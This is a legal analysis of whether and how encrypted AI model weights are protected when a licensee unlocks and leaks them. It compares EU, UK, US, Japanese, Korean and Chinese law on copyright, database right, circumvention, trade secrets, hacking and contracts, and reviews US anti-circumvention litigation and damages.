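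The Wolters Kluwer piece relies on a later case, *Verlag Esterbauer*, in which the court accepted that a topographical map can be a database. The judges considered the value of the extracted material to anyone interested in it, not only to a typical user. The piece argues that weights may therefore qualify if people want them. But someone who copies the roads from a map still has information about roads, whereas people who want weights nearly always want the whole set. The best counterexample may be hobbyists who splice layers from one model into another, and even they take millions of numbers at a time.

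### Whether training obtains data or creates it

Even if weights are a database, the maker must show substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The leading case is *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*. The Board organised British racing and kept a database of races and runners. William Hill, a bookmaker, displayed some of that information on its betting site without the Board's permission.

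According to the European Court of Justice's *Press Release Nº 89/04* (2004), investment in "obtaining" covers the resources used to find and collect existing materials, but not those used to create them. The Board had spent money deciding when and where each race would be held and which horses would run, so it had created that information. Checking a horse's identity before adding it to the list counted as part of creating the list, not as verification. *Court of Appeal Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, explains that the Board therefore had no database right in the lists.

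Suppose a French developer spends €40 million on computing to train a model, €5 million on collecting and checking the training text, and a few hundred euros on storing the finished file. The €40 million looks like investment in creating data, because the trained values didn't exist before training. The €5 million is the right kind of investment, but it went into the training set, a separate database that the lock doesn't protect. Only the few hundred euros went into arranging the weights, and that is too little to count as a substantial investment.

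The Wolters Kluwer piece gives two answers. One is that the weights represent information that already existed in the training data, so training collects it. This is a reasonable description of what a model learns. But if it means that the numbers themselves already existed, the same argument would have protected football fixture lists, since every date in them was already in the calendar, and the leagues lost that case.

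The other answer, that training counts as investment in presentation because it structures raw data, conflicts with *OPAP*, where the judges defined presentation as arranging the materials contained in the database and making them individually accessible. Training does neither for the weights. The network's design fixes where each number goes before training starts, and training then changes the values.

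Verification is no better. A developer may spend a great deal on testing a model, but the tests measure how the model behaves, not whether each number in the file is accurate, and it isn't clear what would make a weight inaccurate.

The judges said that makers who create their own data can still have the right if they also made a substantial investment, independent of creating the data, in obtaining, verifying or presenting it. Such an investment is hard to find for weights.

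A developer might also argue that copying the weights extracts the training set, which may well be a protected database. This argument relies on Franceschelli and colleagues' theory that weights are a compressed version of the training set. The developer would have to show that the file holds a substantial part of the set in a recoverable form, but most training text leaves too little trace in the weights to be recovered.

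The database right would be valuable to a developer because it lasts 15 years, and a Wolters Kluwer author thinks that retraining or fine-tuning could start a new term and that the original developer could control some modified versions. But Article 11 of the database directive limits the right to companies and individuals based in the EU, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta couldn't claim it for models they made in the United States. A European developer is therefore the most likely to claim the right in a European court, which would probably reject the claim based on existing cases.

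### Packages that mix code and weights

Nintendo sold its DS and Wii consoles with a two-part lock. Each game carried an encrypted code, and the console would not run anything without it. This blocked both pirated games and other companies' software. PC Box, an Italian seller, offered equipment that disabled the lock, together with independent software. It argued that customers wanted to play music and films on their consoles, and that Nintendo's real aim was to stop them.

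The European judges held that the 2001 directive protects games because they contain graphics and sound with creative value of their own. Otherwise, PC Box might have fallen outside Article 6, since a game is partly a computer program. The judges also accepted that a lock can be split between a game and a console.

This suggests how a European court might treat a package of code and weights. Encrypting uncopyrighted weights together with the developer's own software could work in the Ninth Circuit, but it doesn't by itself bring the package under Article 6, because software falls under the other directive. The developer would have to add copyrighted material that isn't a program, such as a written manual or the 1,000 hand-written answers used for fine-tuning. A lock on that package would at least restrict the copying of a protected text.

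But the judges in *Nintendo* made this trick much less useful by limiting legal protection to locks that are meant to prevent acts requiring the copyright owner's permission and that go no further than necessary. National judges have to consider whether another lock would interfere less with lawful activities while protecting the owner about as well. They should compare cost, practicality and effectiveness, though no lock has to be perfect.

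Encrypting the manual and the weights separately would protect the manual just as well with almost no extra work, and the manual's lock would not stop anyone from copying numbers that copyright doesn't protect. A judge could therefore find that the single lock restricts more than it needs to. The developer might argue that two locks are harder to manage than one, but that argument is weak when both are ordinary file encryption.

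The fine-tuned model with weights $W + \Delta W$ is a closer case. If a court found that copyright protected $\Delta W$ as something other than a program, the developer could argue that, once merged, $W$ and $\Delta W$ can't be locked separately. The other side would point out that developers often distribute adapters as separate files.

The judges also told the Italian court to look at how people actually used PC Box's equipment, especially how often they used it to run pirated games. Such evidence could hurt a developer who relied on a manual. If nearly everyone who downloaded an unlocking tool kept the weights and threw the manual away, the supplier could argue that the tool was hardly ever used to infringe copyright.

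Memorised songs, as in *GEMA*, don't solve the problem either, because Article 6(3) requires the rightholders themselves to control the use of the work through the lock.

### The British version

The United Kingdom wrote these rules into its *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* while it was an EU member and still has them. Section 296 covers locks on computer programs, and sections 296ZA to 296ZF cover locks on other works. SCL's *Anti-circumvention* traces this split to the EU's decision to leave its existing software law unchanged.

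Section 296 covers people who deal in tools whose sole intended purpose is circumvention, but not circumvention itself. Unlike the Software Directive, it also covers anyone who publishes information intended to help others remove a program's lock. In both cases, the person must know or have reason to believe that somebody will use the tool or information to make infringing copies. If weights were a copyrighted program, a blog post explaining how to extract them could therefore be unlawful in Britain even if it included no software.

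Section 296ZA bans knowingly circumventing a lock on any copyright work other than a computer program, and Parliament extended the ban to database right. A cryptography researcher is exempt unless the circumvention, or the publication of the results, harms the rightholder. Unlike American law, the exemption doesn't require the researcher to ask the developer first, but posting the unlocked weights would almost certainly lose it. The definitions in section 296ZF also confine these provisions to acts that copyright restricts, so Parliament had put much of the *Nintendo* limit into the statute a decade before the judgment.

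Supplying circumvention tools can be a crime under section 296ZB, punishable by up to two years in prison. The offence covers making tools for sale, dealing in them as a business, and distributing them free on a scale that harms the copyright owner. It doesn't apply to locks on programs, and Parliament didn't extend it to database right. A supplier would therefore risk prison over a lock on weights only if the package contained some other kind of copyright work.

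If weights had copyright as a computer program under section 9(3), the British rule on computer-generated works, the developer would still have no claim for circumvention itself. Section 296A of the 1988 Act also weakens the developer's contract, because it voids any term that forbids a licensee to study or test, in the ways the Act allows, how a program works.

### One leak among 1,000 European licensees

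Suppose a developer based in the EU supplies locked weights to 1,000 licensees there, and one of them removes the lock and posts an unencrypted copy. The contract forbids both acts. The table assumes that national law follows the directives and that the package contains no other protected work.

| Act | Weights are a copyrighted program | Weights are a protected database | Weights have no protection |
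|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee decrypts and saves a plain copy | Copyright infringement, but no ban on circumvention itself; breach of contract | Illegal circumvention; infringement of database right; breach of contract | Breach of contract |
| Licensee posts the plain copy | Copyright infringement; breach of contract | Infringement of database right; breach of contract | Breach of contract |
| Outsider publishes a tool made for this lock | Illegal if circumvention is its sole intended purpose | Illegal under the rules on tools in Article 6(2) | No violation of either directive |
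| Stranger downloads the plain copy | Copyright infringement | Infringement of database right | No violation of either directive |

The last column is the most likely one, and it matches the American result. If the developer is American, the middle column disappears.

In the other two columns, the developer can sue everyone who downloads the file, but under copyright or the database right rather than the ban on circumvention. The ban helps the developer most against an outsider who publishes a tool but never copies the weights. In Britain, that outsider could also be liable for publishing only instructions, if the weights were a copyrighted program.

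A developer whose weights have no protection would have to rely on law outside both directives. Article 9 of the 2001 directive leaves contract, trade-secret and conditional-access law intact, and none of these depends on copyright.

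## Laws that protect locked data without copyright

Some laws protect restricted data because a business has invested in it, so a developer can use them even if nobody counts as the author of the weights. Japan's law is probably the most helpful, and it can apply to a stranger who knowingly downloads a leaked copy. China's looks strong against companies. In the United States and most of Europe, a developer has to rely on general laws about trade secrets, hacking and contracts, which mostly work only against the licensee.

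### Japan's rules on unlocking tools

The Government of Japan's *Unfair Competition Prevention Act* (1993) has separate rules for locks and data. The rules for locks cover "technological restriction measures", which businesses use to stop people from viewing images, listening to sounds, running programs, processing information or recording any of these. One qualifying method is to convert the material so that a device has to convert it back, as encryption does. The definition doesn't mention copyright, and it covers both programs and information, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether weights are one or the other.

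These rules forbid only selling, importing or providing online a device or program that defeats such a lock, or offering a service that does so. If the program has other uses, the supplier breaks the law only by supplying it for the purpose of defeating the lock. A licensee who decrypts a copy at home doesn't break these rules, and neither does someone who shares the decrypted weights, because neither supplies an unlocking tool or service.

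Posting the key is riskier, because the Act also covers codes that defeat a lock. A textbook from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the example of posting illegally obtained serial codes on the internet. A decryption key is probably similar enough to be covered.

A supplier who seeks wrongful gain, or wants to harm the business using the lock, faces up to five years in prison. Tools supplied for testing or research on locks are exempt. METI's textbook describes a case, decided by Japan's Supreme Court in 2021, in which three people received suspended prison sentences and fines for distributing a program that disabled the screen-capture block in e-book software. The authorised viewer had already opened the books, much as a licensed program has already decrypted the weights when somebody copies them from memory. It is unclear whether section 1201 covers that kind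 of copying, but in Japan a person who supplied a tool for it might well be liable.

### Japan's protection for restricted data

Japan added rules protecting "shared data with limited access" in 2018, and they took effect on July 1, 2019, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO). For data to qualify, a business must provide it regularly to specific people, have accumulated enough of it to be valuable, and control access to it electronically.

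Model weights seem to qualify as shared data with limited access. METI's *Guidelines on Shared Data with Limited Access* (2019), which don't bind the courts, list trained models among the technical information that the rules protect. They also cover a collection of data needed to run a particular program, if creating it took labour and money, which fairly describes a weights file. Recipients count as specific people regardless of their number, even if the developer sells to anyone who pays.

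The type of lock matters. The guidelines accept passwords, tokens, product activation, and encryption combined with a check of the user's identity, but not a lock that prevents copying while leaving the data open to everyone. A licence server or a hardware check should therefore be enough, but an encrypted file whose key sits inside a program that anyone can download may not be. The rules also exclude data identical to what the public can lawfully get for free. A developer who wants to give locked weights away should at least require registration, because the guidelines treat free data for registered members as restricted.

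The Act forbids acquiring the data by "theft, fraud, duress, or other wrongful means", so breaking the lock is not in itself a violation, as with the rules about tools. METI thinks disabling encryption can be wrongful if it offends public order and morality. Someone who gets past the lock without taking the data probably does nothing unlawful. METI would also allow a company to unlock a rival's product offline to make its own product compatible, if the terms of sale didn't clearly forbid it.

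A licensee has usually received the data lawfully, so a different provision applies. The licensee violates it by disclosing the data for wrongful gain or to harm the holder, and a breach of contract alone is not enough. Selling a plain copy clearly violates the provision. It is less clear whether posting the weights out of a belief that models should be open does too, though METI's textbook, discussing the same phrase in the rules on trade secrets, says the gain need not be financial and can go to someone else.

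The most important difference from American law concerns people who get the data from someone else. Suppose a hobbyist in Osaka downloads leaked weights from a forum where the poster boasts of having broken the lock to sell copies. If she knows this, both downloading the weights and running the model are unfair competition. If she honestly believed the file was an official release, she has done nothing wrong. If the developer later sends her convincing proof of the leak, she may keep using the weights but generally may not pass them on.

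The stranger has no duty to investigate. For trade secrets, Japanese law also applies to people who fail to notice a theft through gross negligence, but for shared data it requires actual knowledge. A warning from the developer gives her that knowledge if it includes clear grounds, but a bare accusation does not. METI lists a match with a digital watermark as one way to show that her data is the developer's.

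The protection can extend to some modified models. Under METI's guidelines, a product made from the data is no longer covered once it differs from the original, unless it is virtually equivalent to the original or contains it. A fine-tuned model distributed as an adapter together with the unchanged base weights should therefore be covered. A smaller model trained on the leaked model's answers probably would not be.

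Developers can get injunctions and damages under these rules, but there are no criminal penalties. METI explains that there had been few cases of this kind and that the government didn't want to discourage businesses from using data. The protection used to exclude any data that its holder kept secret, which could have been a problem for a developer who hides the plain weights from everyone. A 2023 revision, which the WTO also records, removed that problem by limiting the exclusion to trade secrets, which have their own protection.

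### South Korea's version

The Republic of Korea's *Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act* (1998) has had similar rules since April 2022. They protect technical or business information that a business accumulates and manages electronically in substantial amounts and supplies to specific people. As in Japan, the rules at first excluded data that its holder kept secret. In January 2024 the National Assembly narrowed that exclusion to trade secrets, according to Shin & Kim's *Unfair Competition Prevention Act Amendment Passes the National Assembly* (2024).

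Chambers' *Amendments to Korea's Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act*, written by the law firm Lee & Ko, lists four forbidden kinds of conduct:

- an outsider obtains the data through theft, deception, illegal access or other unlawful means, or uses or discloses data obtained that way
- someone with permission to use the data discloses or misuses it for unfair profit or to harm its owner
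- a third person knowingly acquires, uses or discloses data that came from either of these
- somebody supplies technology or services whose main purpose is to defeat the data's technical protection

Only the last of the four, supplying the tool, is a crime, with a maximum of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. South Korea punishes the person who supplies the tool more severely than the person who uses it to take the data. An outsider who breaks in and keeps the data without using it still violates the first rule, which Shin & Kim's *Recent Legislative Trends in Data Protection* (2021) quotes as forbidding both acquiring and using the data. A licensee who unlocks a copy out of curiosity and keeps it private doesn't obviously fall under any of the four.

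Korean legislators chose to regulate conduct rather than give anyone ownership of data because exclusive rights might have kept data from circulating, as Moon explains in *Legal Issues of Illegal Use of Data under the Korean Unfair Competition Prevention Act*. The drawback for developers is that it is hard to take legal action against someone who innocently downloads their weights.

The Act also has a catch-all clause that forbids businesses from using, without permission and contrary to fair commercial practice, something that another person achieved through substantial investment or effort. In July 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court (2026) made this clause harder to use. A start-up that published reviews had given another company its review data and an API for looking up the reviews, then accused that company of using both to build a competing service. According to Shin & Kim, which represented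 the accused company, the Seoul High Court awarded damages, but the Supreme Court sent the case back and refused to treat the API as a protected achievement. It also held that the accuser must prove that the use was unfair.

Weights that cost millions to train more plausibly count as an achievement than an API for looking up reviews does. But the clause covers only use for one's own business, so it wouldn't help against someone who posts the weights for free.

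### The EU directive on paid services

The EU's 1998 Conditional Access Directive (98/84/EC) mainly protects pay television. It covers broadcasts and online services that customers pay for and can use only with individual authorisation. Member states must ban businesses from making, importing, selling, renting out, installing or advertising "illicit devices", meaning equipment or software designed or adapted to give access without the provider's permission. The directive doesn't require a ban on breaking the lock itself, and it doesn't cover a hobbyist who gives a tool away.

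The directive's protection doesn't depend on copyright, but a weights file is a poor fit because it isn't a service. Once the licensee has the file and the key, the developer provides nothing further. An online licence check that releases a key for each session looks more like a service, and the directive does protect companies that run access controls for others. However, those controls must protect a broadcast or an online service, and a model running on the customer's own machine is arguably neither. Protection also depends on payment, and a developer who gives locked weights away for safety reasons receives none.

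A leaked key would probably fall outside the law as well. In *Football Association Premier League v QC Leisure* (2011), English pubs showed football matches using cheaper decoder cards from abroad. The European Court of Justice held that the cards weren't illicit devices because they had been made and sold with the broadcaster's permission, even if the buyer had given a false name or broken a term limiting the card to private use. A genuine key that one of the 1,000 licensees passes on is much like those cards.

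### Douyin's cartoon filter

The court decision most favorable to developers comes from China and doesn't involve a lock. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had an effect that turned users' photos and videos into cartoon characters in real time. The company trained the model behind it on real-life images paired with characters that artists drew by hand. A rival app, B612, then launched a similar effect that turned people into cartoon girls, and Douyin sued B612's operator, Yiruike.

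The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found that their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers, which process images, were nearly identical. Yiruike offered no evidence of a substantial difference. On March 31, 2025, the court upheld the earlier ruling in Douyin's favor. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes the decision as probably the first of its kind in China.

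Douyin won under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause about honest business conduct, rather than under copyright. The court held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests", as translated in China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025), because Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained an innovative advantage, income and market benefits from it. It found that Yiruike, by using the model directly without permission, had broken the field's accepted business ethics, disrupted competition and harmed consumers in the long run. The EU-funded IP Helpdesk's *Evolving China's Judicial Practice* (2025) adds that Yiruike's effect could replace Douyin's.

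This reasoning avoids the authorship problem. The artists' drawings are comparable to the 1,000 hand-written answers in the earlier example, but Douyin only had to show that it had paid for something valuable and that a competitor had taken it. It didn't need to find the artists' expression in the numbers.

That last requirement also limits the ruling. Yiruike sold a competing product. A student who posts the weights on a forum isn't competing with anyone, and nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that the court would have treated the student the same way. The ruling would help most against a company that builds a product on leaked weights, and only if the developer can get the product's weights to compare them.

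China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect on October 15, 2025, does address locks. Article 13 forbids a business to use improper means, such as circumventing or destroying technical management measures, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. It targets whoever obtains the data, whereas Japan's rules on locks target the supplier of the circumvention tool. Model weights seem to be data in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Douyin ruling predates Article 13 and so doesn't interpret it.

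An American developer would struggle to bring a similar claim at home. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, and it can do so even when it gives the developer no protection. Henderson and Lemley think this doctrine, called preemption, makes many state-law claims over models questionable.

### Whether weights stay a trade secret

In both the United States and the EU, trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, regardless of who wrote it, if the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that never leave the developer's servers are a strong candidate for this protection. Giving them to 1,000 licensees in locked form weakens the claim but doesn't destroy it, because the licensees hold only the encrypted file.

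Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that an owner who sues must show they took reasonable precautions. Encryption ought to count as one, especially if the key stays in hardware. A key poorly hidden in the licensee's program is weaker evidence, and a sensible developer would add a confidentiality agreement.

The agreement may matter more than the encryption. In *Mars v Teknowledge* (1999), Teknowledge had broken the encryption in Mars's coin-checking machine to learn how to recalibrate it. The English judge held that the encrypted information wasn't confidential, since anyone could buy the machine and, with enough skill, decrypt it. The encryption showed that Mars didn't want people to read the information, but it didn't oblige buyers to comply.

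American law reaches a similar result through its definition of theft. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by examining it, from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. In *Chicago Lock v. Fanberg* (1982), a lock manufacturer kept secret its list matching serial numbers to keys. Two locksmiths published a manual of key codes that they and other locksmiths had worked out by picking locks for customers, and a federal appeals court held that the two hadn't stolen the secret.

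A person who lawfully gets a locked model without signing anything can therefore argue that decrypting it is reverse engineering. A contract largely rules out this argument. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows people to take apart a product in their lawful possession only if no valid duty bars them from acquiring the secret, and US law treats breaching a duty of secrecy as itself improper. A developer is therefore in a decent position if it has 1,000 named licensees who have all promised confidentiality, but in a bad one if it puts the encrypted file on a public website for anyone to download and attack.

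People who download leaked weights can be liable under trade secret law if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody stole them. But the claim weakens as the weights spread, because information that everyone has is no longer secret. The programmers who released DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, faced trade secret claims as well as claims under section 1201. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had republished DeCSS, because the program had spread so widely by the time the DVD industry asked for the order that the secret had probably been lost (*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*). The same could happen with the leaked weights of a popular model, which could spread just as fast.

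Japan's rules on restricted data offer better protection after a leak. They don't depend on secrecy, and METI's guidelines treat data as open only if somebody has lawfully provided it to the public for free. So an unlawful leak shouldn't end the protection, however many people have the file.

### Hacking a file on one's own machine

Most computer-misuse laws forbid getting into a computer without permission. Much of the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), depends on whether somebody has accessed or damaged a computer, as Siva Kumar and colleagues explain. These laws are a poor match for a licensee who decrypts weights on its own office computer, because the licensee already has permission to access that computer.

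The developer could reply that the licensee exceeded that permission by opening a file that was off limits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person "exceeds authorized access" under the CFAA only by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, but he didn't violate the CFAA because he was allowed to use the database. The justices were thinking of a computer whose owner decides what is closed. Here the licensee owns the computer, so the rule may not cover an encrypted file on it, even though such a file sounds like a closed part.

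British law gives the developer a slightly better argument. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control access "to the program or data" and has no consent from someone who is. Because the test refers to the data as well as the machine, a developer could argue that it alone is entitled to control access to the plain weights, wherever they are. But if the weights have no copyright, that entitlement would have to come from the licence, and it would be odd for a private contract to turn what people do on their own computers into a crime. No court seems to have tested this argument on a locked file of this kind.

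The laws become much more useful when the attack touches someone else's machine:

- An outsider who breaks into a licensee's server to take the weights has committed ordinary hacking.
- An attacker who sends a forged attestation to the developer's key server has tricked the developer's own computer into handing over the key, so the CFAA may apply even if a court doubts that this is circumvention under section 1201.
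- If a cloud company owns and runs the equipment, as AWS does with the Claude models on customers' premises, a customer who tampers with it doesn't have the owner's permission.

How a developer delivers the model can therefore matter more than the wording of the statute. These laws don't cover a stranger who later downloads the unlocked weights from a public website, because that doesn't involve breaking into anything.

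### What a contract can and cannot do

A contract is the simplest protection, and it doesn't depend on how the law classifies weights. The licensee promises not to unlock or share the model, and owes damages for breaking the promise. A developer who gives each licensee a slightly different copy may be able to tell which licensee leaked the model.

American courts have enforced licence terms over material without copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. The appeals court assumed that the listings had no copyright and enforced the licence anyway. It held that copyright law doesn't override such a contract, because copyright applies against everyone while the contract bound only the buyer.

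Other courts disagree. Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, sued Google for showing its transcriptions in search results in breach of its terms of use. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the claim, holding that a promise not to copy was too similar to copyright (*ML Genius v. Google*). Henderson and Lemley warn that some courts will not enforce a term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves people free to copy.

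A developer has two possible answers to the argument that copyright law preempts its contract. The first is that the contract forbids removing a lock and revealing a secret, which is more than a ban on copying. The second is that preemption applies only to the kinds of material that copyright law deals with, and if no human wrote the weights, they may not be that kind of material. The second answer is risky because courts have often applied preemption to material that is too unoriginal for copyright. The first is safer, and a careful developer would write the licence to support it.

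A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, even if it is perfectly enforceable. The developer can require each licensee to impose the same terms on anyone who receives the model, but a leaker won't impose them. METI's textbook says that a Japanese court can issue an injunction against the parties to a data contract, but not against outsiders. Henderson and Lemley note that open-weight licences normally rely on copyright to bind people who never negotiated anything, so a licence attached to uncopyrighted weights may have very little force once the file has changed hands.

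### Proposals for new laws

A legislature could fill most of these gaps by copying Japan. It would have to define restricted model weights, forbid acquiring them by breaking a lock, and extend liability to anyone who knowingly takes a leaked copy. In the United States, liability for taking leaked copies would invite the objection raised in *Elcom*, that Congress can't use its power over commerce to create something like copyright in unoriginal material. A rule that applies only to people who know about the leak would be easier to defend than a right against everyone.

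California already has one small rule of this kind. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large AI providers to label their systems' output invisibly and to make licensees keep that labelling working. According to Henderson and Lemley, if a licensee removes the labelling, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute and doesn't depend on copyright, but it applies only to licensees and only to the labelling.

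In 2024 the NTIA, the US telecoms agency, mentioned a broader option in which a government agency could review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. That might improve the terms, but they still wouldn't bind people who never agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws that directly restrict harmful uses of AI. Such laws would apply to anyone who has the model, whether they are a licensee or downloaded a leaked copy.

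A ban on model extraction would address a different problem. In extraction, somebody sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy. When researchers demonstrated this on commercial services in 2016, one of the affected companies replied that intellectual property law would deter thieves. Siva Kumar and colleagues objected that this assumed the law applied. They thought copyright in the code probably wouldn't cover a reconstruction, and that terms of service wouldn't bind outsiders if the copier released the model publicly.

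Locked weights are also exposed to extraction. A licensee who runs the model on their own machine can query it continuously without the developer noticing, and train another model on the answers without breaking the lock. Circumvention laws, including Japan's and China's, barely address this. A statute could forbid extraction, but it would have to distinguish it from ordinary use, since a licensee has paid for the answers. Bills on weights or extraction may be pending in several countries, and a developer should check for these before relying on the position described here.

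### Whom each law reaches

The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 licensees, one of whom unlocks the weights on their own machine and posts an unlocked copy. In this example, the weights have no copyright, every licensee has signed a confidentiality agreement, and each law applies where the person acts.

| Law | What it needs | Licensee who unlocks and posts | Supplier of an unlocking tool | Stranger who downloads the plain copy |
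|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, rules on locks | A lock that a business uses to restrict access or copying | No, unless they also supply a key, tool or service | Yes | No |
| Japan, rules on data | Valuable data supplied to specific people behind an access control | Yes, if they wanted wrongful gain or to cause harm | Not for the tool alone | Yes, if they know that the leak was wrongful |
| South Korea, rules on data | Much the same as in Japan | Yes, if they wanted unfair profit or to cause harm | Yes, and it is a crime | Yes, if they know where the weights came from |
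| EU Conditional Access Directive | A paid online service with individual authorisation | No | Only a commercial supplier, and only if the model counts as a service | No |
| China, unfair competition | A valuable model or data, and unfair conduct by a business | Yes, if the licensee is a business | Unclear | Only a business that uses the weights unfairly |
| Trade secrets, US and EU | Secrecy and reasonable precautions | Yes | Only if the tool reveals a secret, such as a key | Yes, if they know or should know, until the weights are common knowledge |
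| Computer misuse, US | Access to a computer without permission | Probably not | Usually not | No |
| Contract | An agreement that a court will enforce | Yes | Only if the supplier is also a licensee | No |

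## What lawsuits, prosecutions and takedowns show

Companies have sued under section 1201 for more than 25 years. They usually win against people and businesses they can find, but winning rarely gets the tool or file out of circulation. No case over locked weights is publicly known, so the evidence comes from locks on films, e-books and games, and from leaks of AI files that had no lock.

### Twenty-three years of court opinions

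In 2024 the law professor Clark Asay published the first systematic count of section 1201 decisions, *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*. In January 2022 his team searched the legal database Westlaw for federal cases that cited any part of the section. They found 337 and discarded 132 in which the court hadn't based a decision on section 1201. That left 205 cases with 209 opinions, 17 of them from appeals courts. The Supreme Court has never interpreted the section.

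Nine opinions a year is very few for a national law. An earlier study that Asay co-wrote found 347 opinions on fair use, although it covered five fewer years and left out some procedural rulings.

Of the 209 opinions, 97 concerned software and 57 concerned films and television. About half of those 57 involved the satellite broadcaster Dish Network. Music companies had lobbied hard for the law, but only two opinions concerned music.

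A business was among the plaintiffs in 89% of the opinions, and at least one individual was among the defendants in 57%. Asay thinks the second figure is too low, because many of the defendant companies were really one person. Many defendants never replied. About 22% of the opinions dealt with requests for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the other side doesn't respond. The figure for other copyright litigation is about 5%. Plaintiffs won 98% of these requests in the opinions Asay studied.

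| Opinions counted | Plaintiff won | Defendant won |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69% | 34% |
| All, without default judgments | 60% | 43.5% |
| Ninth Circuit | 81% | 24% |
| Ninth Circuit, without default judgments | 76% | 30% |
| Other circuits | 59% | 42% |
| Other circuits, without default judgments | 49.5% | 53% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because both sides won something in a few opinions. Asay suspects plaintiffs do so well in the Ninth Circuit because they haven't had to connect the broken lock to copyright infringement since Judge Callahan's ruling in the World of Warcraft case. That is plausible, but he didn't test whether the Ninth Circuit also hears stronger cases.

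A developer of locked weights shouldn't treat 69% as its own chance of winning, because most of these plaintiffs were protecting software, films or text, which can clearly be copyrighted. The developer would first have to persuade the court that weights can be copyrighted too.

Only about 7% of the opinions analysed any of the permanent exceptions, and the exceptions for encryption research and security testing each came up in under 2%, so a researcher who breaks a lock on a model would find very few decisions to rely on. Asay attributes the low numbers to the narrow drafting of the exceptions.

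Plaintiffs won in 140 of the civil opinions. Courts granted an injunction in 53% of those wins and statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, in 37%. Many of the other wins came too early in the case for the court to grant a remedy. No court in the study awarded actual damages.

Some awards were very large. A California court ordered a company and its founder to pay more than $215 million, and a Florida court ordered an individual to pay Dish Network more than $51 million. Other judges were more lenient. Craigslist, the classified-ads site, asked for between $575 million and $7.2 billion in one case and got about $1 million. In another case, a defendant filed a document called "A Plea for Mercy", and the judge set aside the default judgment and let him respond to the claims.

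Plaintiffs who win damages may also be unable to collect them. In 2021 a magistrate judge in Virginia recommended $82 million in damages against Tofig Kurbanov, who ran websites that copied the sound from online videos. Kurbanov lived in Russia and had stopped taking part in the case.

### The people who never reach court

Court opinions are a poor sample of disputes, as Asay acknowledges. Judges rarely write one when a case settles or goes to a jury, and a threatening letter that works leaves no court record. Older cases are probably underrepresented, because federal courts didn't have to post all their opinions online until 2005. A "win" in the table may mean only that the plaintiff survived a motion to dismiss.

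The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many people broke a lock in those years, so nobody can calculate the chance that someone who breaks one will be sued. A low count of court opinions could mean that the law deters most people, but it could equally mean that owners seldom discover who broke the lock or don't think a lawsuit is worth the money.

Asay gives the first explanation some weight. He also points to the small number of people able to break locks, the triennial exemptions, and the decline of locks on downloaded music and in open-source software. His data can't separate these causes.

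The sample is least informative about capable attackers. It includes only defendants whom the owner could identify, or at least serve with court papers, and who were worth suing. It would miss an attacker who hid well or a foreign intelligence service. The high win rate therefore applies only after the hardest step, finding the person responsible.

### What one act of circumvention costs

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets out the penalties in sections 1203 and 1204. In a civil case, the injured party can choose between two kinds of damages:

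- statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service"
- its actual losses, plus any profits the violator made that those losses don't already cover

The court can also issue an injunction, impound or destroy equipment, and order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. It can triple the damages if the defendant violates the section again within three years of losing an earlier case, and reduce or cancel them if the defendant had no reason to know the act was illegal.

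If one of the 1,000 licensees decrypts the weights once and posts them for free, and a court accepts that the weights are a protected work, the licensee has committed one act of circumvention. The statutory damages for that act are between $200 and $2,500, whatever the model is worth. A developer who spent $50 million on training would be limited to the same range as a film studio whose customer unlocked a single disc.

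The developer would probably prefer actual damages. If it could prove that 50 customers cancelled licences worth $100,000 each because of the leak, its losses would be $5 million. But the loss has to result from the violation, and under section 1201 the violation is the decryption, not the posting. A court might treat the posting as a natural consequence of the decryption, or it might tell the developer to sue over the posting under copyright or contract law. None of the 140 opinions Asay studied awarded actual damages, which suggests that plaintiffs seldom find them worth pursuing.

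Legal fees could easily exceed the statutory damages. Asay cites an estimate of about $300,000 for an average federal copyright lawsuit, which is 120 times the maximum statutory damages for one act. But courts don't have to make the loser pay the winner's fees, and they did so in only about 15% of the opinions that plaintiffs won.

The total also depends on how a court counts acts. A large model usually comes in several files. If the developer encrypted 30 files separately and the licensee decrypted them all, a court that counted each file as a separate act would award between $6,000 and $75,000.

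Suppliers of tools face much larger sums. If 1,000 people download an unlocking program, one reading of the statute allows an award for each download, for a total of $200,000 to $2.5 million. Some courts count only the defendant's own acts, which could be a single upload. Asay wants Congress to adopt the narrower reading because the broader one can produce absurd totals.

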